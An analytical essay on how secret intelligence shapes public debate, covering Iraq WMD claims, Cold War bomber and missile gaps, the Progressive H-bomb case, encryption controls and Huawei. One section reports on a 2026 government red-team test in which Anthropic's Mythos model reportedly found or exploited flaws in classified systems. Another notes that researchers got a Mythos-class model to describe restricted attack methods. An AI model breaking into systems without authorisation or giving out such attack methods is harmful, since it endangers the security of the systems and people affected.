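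The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by removing the caveats. Its vice-chairman, Jay Rockefeller, complained that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". He was mostly right, but the Carnegie Endowment also lists alarming claims that appeared only in the classified version, including one that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Officials may have cut some of these claims to protect sources. Parts of the committee's discussion of the white paper were at first blacked out while the CIA reviewed them, as the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, noted at the time.

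The British government published a dossier on Iraq on 24 September 2002 in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which had never produced a public document before. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, later led a review of the intelligence. In a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), he said that the dossier had left out the committee's warnings about how little intelligence it had, and that publishing in the committee's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The prime minister, Tony Blair, had told Parliament that the dossier was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". According to PBS (2004), the reviewers thought this may have added to the impression that the intelligence was stronger than it was.

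The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. Butler judged that the report behind this claim was unclear and that the committee should not have included it in that form. The flaw was already in the secret assessment before it was rewritten for the public. Butler found no deliberate distortion.

### Why insiders did not correct the record

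One group of British analysts, Brian Jones and his staff, objected before publication that parts of the dossier went beyond the evidence. Their superiors overruled them based on an intelligence report, which they withheld from Jones's experts under need-to-know rules even though the experts were cleared and could have judged it. Butler found that the objections were justified and that the experts should have seen the report.

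American legislators could read the estimate's dissents, but they could not quote them in a speech or describe them to voters. Senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees pressed the CIA to declassify more, with some success. On 9 October the *New York Times* printed a letter in which the CIA judged Iraq unlikely to give such weapons to terrorists. The dissents on the tubes stayed secret until the following July.

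An analyst who sees a misleading public version can leak what it leaves out, but risks being prosecuted and losing their career. The public and the press also tend to believe a leak less than a president's statement, because it lacks official authority. Kaufmann observes that far more leaks against the Iraq war came after the invasion than during the debate over whether to invade.

### Kaufmann's argument and the replies to it

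Many political scientists expect democracies to avoid needless wars because open debate exposes bad arguments. They call this open debate the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann asked why it had failed over Iraq, and his answer begins with threat inflation, the presentation of a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. He gives four signs of it:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
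- worst-case claims about many questions that have little to do with one another;
- stricter standards for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence;
- circular reasoning, such as using Saddam Hussein's supposed hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

He thought the administration's case met all four, and he named five reasons why it had succeeded. First, officials changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region to whether it could deter Saddam from attacking Americans. This split the opposition, because people who trusted containment could still fear a terrorist attack. Second, the White House controlled what intelligence came out. Third, presidents carry more authority on national security than their critics do. Fourth, the press, outside experts and the opposing party did little to check the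 claims. In one two-week sample of television news in early 2003, only 4% of the sources quoted were Americans expressing scepticism. Fifth, the attacks of September 2001 had left people frightened.

Control over intelligence let the administration disclose selectively, releasing the parts of a secret assessment that favoured its policy and withholding the rest. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN inspectors about them. American officials cited his statements that Iraq had lied to inspectors but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war. Kaufmann also counted forty caveats or official dissents that the administration kept secret when it released part of the 2002 estimate.

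The main reply is that the error was sincere and widely shared. President Bush pointed out that many countries' intelligence services had believed the weapons existed, and the WMD Commission agreed that other major services had. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' judgements, and the analysts all told it that pressure had not changed their conclusions. Kaufmann relied partly on serving and retired officials, many of them unnamed, who had complained of such pressure. Complaints from unnamed officials are hard to check, but few analysts would admit to a presidential commission that they had changed a judgement to please their superiors.

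The commission's findings count against Kaufmann's claim that the agencies had not made the mistakes. But people can sincerely believe that Iraq had weapons and still publish only the evidence that would persuade others. Foreign agreement was also weaker on some points. British intelligence accepted that a modified version of the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but had no definitive evidence that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

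*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes Kaufmann's explanation of why the public accepted the case, arguing that neither presidential power nor fear after September 2001 accounts for it. Secrecy alone does not seem to explain it either, because contrary findings were public. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and had visited 141 sites by 7 March 2003, when their director told the Security Council publicly that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Public belief in the programme fell only slightly, which Kaufmann attributes partly to the government's authority. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52% to 36%.

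### What one alarming report is worth

Selective disclosure can mislead people even if every published report is genuine. Suppose a threat doesn't exist, and ten independent reports each have a 20% chance of raising a false alarm about it. The chance that all ten avoid a false alarm is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. So the chance of at least one false alarm is

**1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%**

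An official who wants an alarming report will probably find one in the file, and the public may see only that one.

How much a published report should change a reader's mind depends on how the official chose it, even if the text is the same. Suppose an official has ten reports on a threat that a reader thinks is 20% likely to be real. Each report, independently, would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the threat were real and 20% of the time if it were not. If the official picked a report at random and it raised the alarm, the reader's estimate should rise to 53%. If the official searched all ten for an alarming one, it should rise only to about 22%, because the search would probably have found one even if the threat were not real. If the reader could see all ten and only two raised the alarm, the estimate should fall below one in a million.

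This assumes the reports are independent. If all ten repeat one informant who is wrong 20% of the time, the chance of a false alarm is only 20%, but any false alarm will appear in all ten reports and could mislead even a reader with the whole file.

Virtually all the American information on Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Officials in the intelligence agencies were sharing serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Powell was trying to remove questionable material from his speech, but nobody told him about the doubts.

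### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

In June 2026, a claim about an AI model reached the public without its conditions, though no document had been released. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had spoken privately with Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, about tests of Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos was the company's most capable model, offered only to vetted organisations. On 11 June, Warner told a hearing that, according to Rudd, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". He was arguing for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release.

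*The Economist* quoted the remark on 14 June. About a week later it spread on social media, where some users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". Intelligence agencies had run a red-team test, an authorised attack meant to find a system's weaknesses, and there had been no outside attack. On 21 June, Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, posted that it would be a mistake to read the remark literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

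Joshi was making an informed guess, as his "surely" shows. The next day, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* reported as fact that the testers had paired Mythos with "other defensive tools" in simulated conditions. The correction had lost its uncertainty, much as the original claim had. The article also dated the test to 11 June, which was the day Warner spoke.

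An unnamed American official then gave the Associated Press a weaker account, saying that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours. As The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out, finding a vulnerability is different from exploiting it, and the official did not claim that Mythos had exploited any within hours.

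Very little is confirmed. Warner made the remark, and one unnamed official has described a test in which Mythos found flaws quickly. The NSA has issued no official statement, according to the International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Britain's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. That makes a striking result plausible but gives no details of this one. The public doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, how much their staff helped, whether "broke into" meant reading secret files, or whether Mythos started with access to the networks. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a model that starts inside one skips what may be a foreign attacker's hardest step.

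The people who could answer these questions have good reasons not to. If the NSA announced which systems had resisted Mythos, it would reveal to foreign spies which ones had not. Warner cannot disclose the details either if they are classified.

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos and a related model. *Tom's Hardware* wrote that Rudd's comment "now appears to supply the missing context" for the order. No public evidence shows that either the test or the comment caused the order. *Fortune* attributed it instead to a warning that Amazon's chief executive gave the Treasury secretary after Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods.

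## Military spending justified by secret assessments

Outsiders may not learn for decades whether the Mythos test had anything to do with the June 2026 order. The files on some older decisions are open, so historians can compare the weapons American officials feared with those their rivals had. During the Second World War, and twice in the 1950s, the United States prepared for foreign weapons that turned out to be few or non-existent. Each time, the spending continued after officials learned this.

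### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. When war began the following year, Germany had uranium, a strong chemical industry and Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Their fear did much to launch the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first bombs. The project is an obvious comparison for proposed state-backed AI programmes, such as the allied "megaproject" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

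The evidence showed what Germany could attempt, but hardly anyone outside the country knew how far its scientists had got. Even a small chance of a German bomb was still enough to justify the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, because such a bomb might have lost the Allies the war. An American bomb could not have stopped Germany from building its own, but it might have deterred Hitler from using it. Congress voted most of the money without knowing what it was for.

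According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that an atomic bomb was unlikely to succeed, and it never built an industrial programme. The Allies didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies to seize documents and question physicists. In Italy it found two physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, who suspected that a German bomb would take at least ten years. This was an educated guess because neither had worked on one, and the mission got no conclusive evidence in Italy.

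The Alsos mission did better in Strasbourg in November 1944. The captured German scientists would not talk, but according to HistoryNet, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg. After reading them with a colleague, he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He later called the evidence irrefutable, in an account quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The following spring, Allied troops reached the German laboratories and removed any remaining doubt.

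The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States tested a bomb in July, and in August it dropped two on Japan. By then the project had other justifications, including the continuing war against Japan and the factories the government had already paid for. These may have been good reasons to continue, but they weren't why the project began. Because Goudsmit's finding was secret, Congress and the public could not debate whether it changed the case for the project.

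The American bomb project, a response to a German programme that barely existed, also helped start a successful Soviet one. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb.

### The bomber gap

The next scare began with Soviet air shows. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) collects documents on American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s, together with a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Kaplan writes that American air attachés in Moscow saw between twelve and twenty Bisons, a new long-range bomber, at a rehearsal in April 1954. On 13 July 1955 they counted twenty-eight, in groups of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it flew.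 Some analysts later wondered whether the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

All the Bison bombers came from one factory in Moscow. Analysts worked out its floor space from captured German aerial photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts and that a second factory would open. They also applied a "learning curve", an American industry rule for how much faster a factory builds aircraft as it gains experience. In 1956 the agencies forecast that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

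American targeting studies had produced the same number, suggesting that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to hit the targets analysts believed it wanted to hit. Analysts therefore found evidence more credible when it fitted this figure. Yarhi-Milo found similar circular reasoning in later estimates.

The Air Force did most of this analysis, because government rules left the assessment of foreign forces to the military services and largely confined the CIA to economics and science. It also had the most to gain from a high estimate, since a large Soviet bomber fleet was a strong argument for a large American one.

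CIA economists under Edward Proctor obtained the data because they had to estimate what the Soviet military cost. They knew from other Soviet industries how to read serial numbers. In the attachés' photographs, the numbers on the Bisons' tails ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Proctor's team concluded that the factory built bombers in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so its production figures were about twice what they should have been.

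The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, but a test like this doesn't need a large one. If the batches had really contained ten aircraft, half of all Bisons would have had numbers in the missing ranges. The chance that ten aircraft picked at random would all fall outside those ranges is

**0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%**

In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, much of it for B-52 bombers. The agencies dropped the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers the following year. In Kaplan's account, Proctor's arguments mattered less to this decision than Soviet progress on missiles. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Analysts now expected missiles instead of bombers, so they could give up the bomber forecast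 without changing their minds about Soviet aims. The United States went on building B-52s until 1962.

### The Gaither Report

In April 1957 Eisenhower's National Security Council asked a panel of outside experts how best to protect civilians from a nuclear attack. H. Rowan Gaither, who chaired the board of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, first led the panel. More than ninety people took part, and they extended the study to America's ability to deter an attack. They reported on 7 November, five weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

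The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints the text. The panel thought the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs, and that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It worried most about the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, which a surprise attack might destroy on the ground. It gave many exact-looking figures for Soviet forces, such as 175 army divisions and 4,000 radars. In a footnote, the panel conceded that none could be precise but called their approximate size well established. Later, it complained that the government had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do.

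The panel asked for $19 billion over five years to protect and enlarge America's striking forces, including money to increase the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. It gave lower priority to another $25 billion for air and missile defences and a national system of fallout shelters. The annual defence budget was then $38 billion.

Officials challenged these proposals in private. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for 16 January record a long argument about shelters. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, supported them partly because the CIA had reported that the Soviet Union was sheltering its own people. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, then said the earlier estimate might have gone too far. He thought one in six Soviet city-dwellers had access to a shelter, but admitted this was a guess. He also said none of the shelters could withstand the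 latest nuclear weapons. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, thought the public would support a large programme only if the administration gave people "a terrific scare".

Eisenhower raised defence spending slightly but set aside most of the panel's proposals. The Kennedy administration later obtained money for many of the weapons the panel had wanted, but failed to get large sums for shelters.

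### The missile gap

Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies had started forecasting Soviet missiles. Kaplan argues that the Air Force essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Dissents on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash programme | None |
| 1958 | 100 by 1959 or 1960; 500 by 1961 or 1962 | None |
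| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961; 350–450 by mid-1963 | Air Force: 640 by mid-1963 |
| August 1960 | 400 by mid-1963 | Air Force: 700. Army and Navy: 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 by mid-1961; 150–300 by mid-1963 | Air Force: at least 120, then 550. Army and Navy: "a few", then 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in service, with little growth for some months | Air Force expected faster deployment |

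Later analysis put the actual number of launchers at four in mid-1960, four in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The first Soviet ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6, used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. The Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site and waited for better missiles. American analysts saw that missile tests were continuing and reasonably, but wrongly, expected the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6 widely.

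The small number of Soviet missile tests was the best early sign that the forecasts were wrong. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs. In November a panel of outside missile experts expected another twenty to thirty tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been fifteen. It concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies accepted this in their next estimates. But the agencies still had no direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union planned to deploy.

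Air Force officers thought the other agencies were overlooking Soviet missiles. They kept their own list of suspected launch sites and at first didn't share the evidence for it with the joint committee on missiles. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand it. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 places. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. CIA analysts calculated that a programme as large as the forecasts implied might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but there was no sign of them. The Strategic Air Command's intelligence staff responded with briefings claiming that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

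### The leaks, and why Eisenhower could not answer them

People outside the agencies compared these forecasts with the American programme. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Comparing this firm schedule with the most missiles the Soviet Union might build made the gap look enormous. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a paper drafted for the agency's own use, blames the crisis on such public comparisons and the shock of the Soviet launches, and concedes only that the estimates "contributed to" it. This somewhat understates their role, since they supplied the Soviet figures for the comparisons.

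The most important leaks came from the Air Force. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel, worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas. In the summer of 1958 he told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been his boss as secretary of the Air Force, that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. Dulles met them both and ordered a check, which found no evidence for the claim. Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier then pointed out that Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile ready. If the Soviet Union had run only six, it could not have a hundred ICBMs in service by 1959 or 1960, as the official forecast said it would. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly reached the same conclusion.

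Symington wrote to Eisenhower that August that the agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that people at the top knew. He was referring partly to the U-2, a spy plane that had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956, and to a radar in Turkey that tracked missile tests. No one in Congress knew about the U-2. Eisenhower had also asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster's account of the failed assumptions behind it made Eisenhower more confident in resisting claims of a new gap, but he could not explain his reasons to voters without discussing secret estimates.

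The administration's reassurances therefore sounded evasive. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. This was a sensible change, but senators suspected that officials had made it to get rid of the gap, and they questioned Dulles about it for hours. Symington asked him whether he didn't know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch or didn't want to say. Dulles answered that the sources on failures were highly sensitive, and that the agencies had too little intelligence about failures before launch.

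Secrecy misled experts as well. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, including RAND, so most of RAND's strategists saw only the Air Force's figures or the even higher ones from the Strategic Air Command. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles, not knowing that some agencies were forecasting 50.

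### What the satellites found

The U-2 could photograph a suspected site in detail, but it could not search a country as large as the Soviet Union. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites, and flights over Soviet territory never resumed.

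In August 1960 a secret satellite called Corona returned its first film. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though in less detail. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. By summer the satellites had covered enough ground to show that many suspected sites had no missiles or were still under construction.

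In September 1961, US intelligence agencies drew on satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. Later analysis put the number at four. Even 25 would have been far too few for a disabling first strike. The United States already had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and probably had since 1959.

The American build-up continued. After Sputnik the government had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, more than the 600 ICBMs that the alarmed Gaither panel had proposed. It also had 41 submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

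### Why the errors lasted

The Air Force helped write forecasts that could increase its own budget, and its officers sincerely believed the threat was large. They therefore had little reason to look for mistakes in their assumptions about factories and shifts. The CIA's economists had more reason to look, partly because they wanted a larger role in military analysis.

But self-interest is a poor test of whose estimate is right. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and gained from low estimates of Soviet missiles, yet their estimates were the most accurate. Others dismissed the Navy's figures partly because its intelligence chief, Keith Brewer, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. He was similarly sceptical about the missiles, and his estimate was nearly right. The CIA, which had no missile programme to fund, at first accepted the forecast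 of 500. British analysts using similar raw intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately but did worse on shorter-range missiles.

The facts that could have corrected the public's view were as secret as the forecasts. Symington's allies heard an alarming number from the Air Force and a reassuring one from the president, but could not compare the evidence for them. A leaker could release the alarming number by itself, while Eisenhower would have had to reveal how he knew it was wrong to rebut it properly.

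By the time he or his successor could show that a threat was small, the weapons had contractors, crews and bases, as well as new justifications, some of them good. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, argued in a 1959 article that deterrence depends on the force that would survive an attack rather than on missile counts, so even a fairly small number of Soviet missiles could be dangerous if American bombers sat unprotected on a few bases. This was a strong reason to put missiles in submarines, which the Soviet Union could hardly find, and it became stronger as the Soviet force grew. In an estimate that the State Department has published, the agencies put that force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, and later in the 1960s they underestimated its growth.

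Wohlstetter's argument concerned what kind of weapons to buy more than how many. The Air Force adopted the parts that helped its budget, such as dispersing its bombers and keeping some in the air, which wore them out sooner. It resisted building shelters to protect the bombers, which might have reduced the need for the rest of the programme. RAND's own calculations still relied on the high forecasts.

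Much of the misleading evidence for the missile gap was public, so this case does not show that secret assessments exaggerate and open debate corrects them. Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact. The best evidence against it came from spy planes, satellites and a spy. Eisenhower, who could see nearly all the evidence, judged the threat better than critics who saw a fraction of it. Intelligence agencies did correct their mistake, but only after four years and a presidential election whose winner had campaigned partly on the missile gap.

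### What publication in 1958 would have changed

Publishing the 1958 estimate alone would have made matters worse, because no agency had yet formally disputed its figures and Symington could have quoted an official forecast of 500 Soviet missiles.

Publishing the evidence would have been more useful. The agencies had counted six ICBM tests, and they admitted in that year's *National Intelligence Estimate*, which the State Department later released, that "serious intelligence gaps" remained about which missiles were operational. Lanphier saw the problem as soon as he accepted the number of tests, and other engineers could have seen it too. Senators already had some of the intelligence. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, Dulles (1957) reported that he had told a Senate subcommittee in closed session almost everything in the Gaither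 Report about Soviet capabilities, but had left out its comparisons with American forces and its timetable of when each side would be stronger.

U-2 photographs would have helped less than people might expect. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the CIA's estimates, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the United States could not search enough Soviet territory until 1961. Even a partial search provides some evidence, though. As an invented example, suppose the U-2 had photographed a fifth of the places where a missile base could be. If the Soviet Union had ten bases scattered at random, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it had only one, the chance of missing it would be 80%. Finding no bases would therefore have been fairly strong evidence against the large, scattered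 force that the Air Force feared and weak evidence against a small one, although the Air Force would have replied that the bases were hidden.

The harm from publication would have depended on the evidence. If the Soviet Union had learned what the radar in Turkey and other listening posts could detect, it might have moved its tests or disguised the signals. It already knew about the U-2 flights, which it had tracked and protested, so secrecy mostly hid them from the American public and the allies. But a public admission would have put pressure on Khrushchev to respond, as he did in May 1960 when he broke up a summit in Paris over the U-2 that Soviet forces had shot down.

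Officials considered publishing the Gaither Report in January 1958, after most of its recommendations had appeared in the *Washington Post*. According to the National Security Council minutes, Vice President Richard Nixon saw no particular problem in releasing the recommendations, but thought it would be dangerous to release the timetable because of its effect on allies and other countries. His concern was reasonable, since publication would have shown the Soviet Union when to attack if the timetable was right, and frightened America's allies needlessly if it was wrong. But the timetable was also the part that most needed outside criticism, because it contained the claim that the danger might become critical by 1959 or early 1960.

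A better opportunity to publish came in 1960, when the agencies stated their disagreements in their secret estimates. Publishing the range of 200 to 700 missiles for mid-1963, and which service held which view, would have exposed few sources. RAND and the Senate would have learned that the Air Force's number was the highest of several. But it would also have revealed to Khrushchev that his bluff was working on part of the American government.

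In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were stronger than the Soviet Union's, but he released no satellite photographs. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed.

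## Technology controls justified by secret evidence

When a government overestimates a rival's missiles, taxpayers bear the cost but rarely have grounds to sue. A control on civilian technology restricts particular publishers, scientists or companies, and they can challenge it in court. A judge then has to decide how much of the government's evidence they may see, and how far to trust officials about the rest.

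### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had read published material, toured weapons factories and interviewed scientists. He thought secrecy about the bomb prevented public debate more than it stopped other countries from building one. The magazine sent his technical material to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department asked the editors to leave it out, and when they refused, the government sued.

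Ordinary classification rules did not cover what Morland had worked out for himself, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did. The Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Much of the government's case against The Progressive was in secret affidavits. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances and read the affidavits, but could not discuss them with their clients. The editor, Erwin Knoll, turned down a clearance because it would have bound him to secrecy about the subject he wanted to cover.

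Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He barred its publication on 26 March. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

With a loss that large, almost any probability of it justifies a ban. Warren's comparison left out how much the ban would lower that probability. To use Morland's article, a country would already have needed fission bombs, factories and a staff of physicists, who could have read the same public sources as Morland. The ban might have reduced the chance of a new hydrogen bomb by very little.

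Over the following months, the secret turned out to be poorly kept. Scientists at the government's Argonne laboratory pointed out that readers could infer a central idea behind the bomb from an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of its inventors. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a more detailed report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. On 16 September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

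The public record was therefore enough to test whether Morland was revealing a secret, but not to determine which of his statements were correct. The government could hardly identify the correct ones in open court. Yet by suing, it signaled to foreign weapons designers that the article was worth reading.

No appeals court ruled on Warren's order. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication), which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

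### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. Mass-market products usually qualified only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

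Anyone could measure how much this limit weakened security. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. But the public could not tell how much the limit helped the NSA read foreign communications, which was its benefit.

The Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. Its encryption method, Skipjack, was classified. Five outside cryptographers examined it in 1993 and found no serious weakness. Nobody has publicly broken the full method since its declassification in 1998, so they were apparently right. But their secret review addressed only the encryption method. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed without knowing how Skipjack worked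 that users could defeat the part of the system that let police find the key. A 16-bit check protected that part, so a user could get past it by trying at most about 65,000 values.

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy as a whole. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, came from a committee of sixteen that included former officials, cryptographers and business executives. Thirteen members obtained clearances and received secret briefings, and the other three declined. The cleared members concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without the classified material. They thought the material mattered for particular operations but not for broad choices about what the law should allow.

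The committee recommended that the government relax but not abolish export controls, make 56-bit products easy to export, and impose no legal limits on encryption within the United States. Readers still had to trust the thirteen cleared members about what was in the briefings. Those members were easier to trust than the NSA, which wanted to keep its access to foreign messages. The three uncleared members also supported the recommendations.

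In November 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control. In the same order, he declared that questions about whether foreign firms sold comparable products could not be disclosed to the public or reviewed by courts without endangering classified information. Exporters most wanted to contest this question, since a ban achieves little if customers can buy the same thing in Germany. Much of the information needed to answer it was publicly available in sales catalogues. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

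Exporters could challenge the licensing rules in court but could hardly challenge the evidence behind them. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption programs but refused to let him export a disk with the same programs. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the law did not allow courts to review that decision. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success arguing that the rules restricted his speech because he could not freely teach his own encryption method, present it at conferences or publish it. A district court agreed that software can be protected speech, but as Mark and Scher point out, the case set no binding precedent. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, before the higher courts had settled the question.

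### Huawei's telephone networks

The American case against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, has always relied partly on secret evidence. In 2012 the House intelligence committee advised American companies not to buy from Huawei and put some of its evidence in a classified annex. The public report focused on Huawei's incomplete answers about its ownership and its ties to the Chinese state. In February 2020 Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said the United States had evidence that Huawei could secretly access information in networks it had sold and maintained. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could do this through the interfaces that let police tap phones. They had shared the intelligence with allies but did not publish it, and Huawei denied the claim. The officials would not say whether they had seen Huawei use this capability.

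Britain had a different source of evidence, a centre near Banbury that had been examining Huawei's equipment and source code since 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. A board led by a senior British cyber-security official supervised the centre from 2014 and published a report each year.

In its 2019 report, the board said Huawei's engineers were using old and inconsistent versions of common software. One version of a product for mobile base stations had contained seventy complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, some with publicly known flaws. Huawei also could not build its software in a repeatable way, so the centre could not be sure the code it inspected matched the code running on British networks. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks.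 But British officials did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

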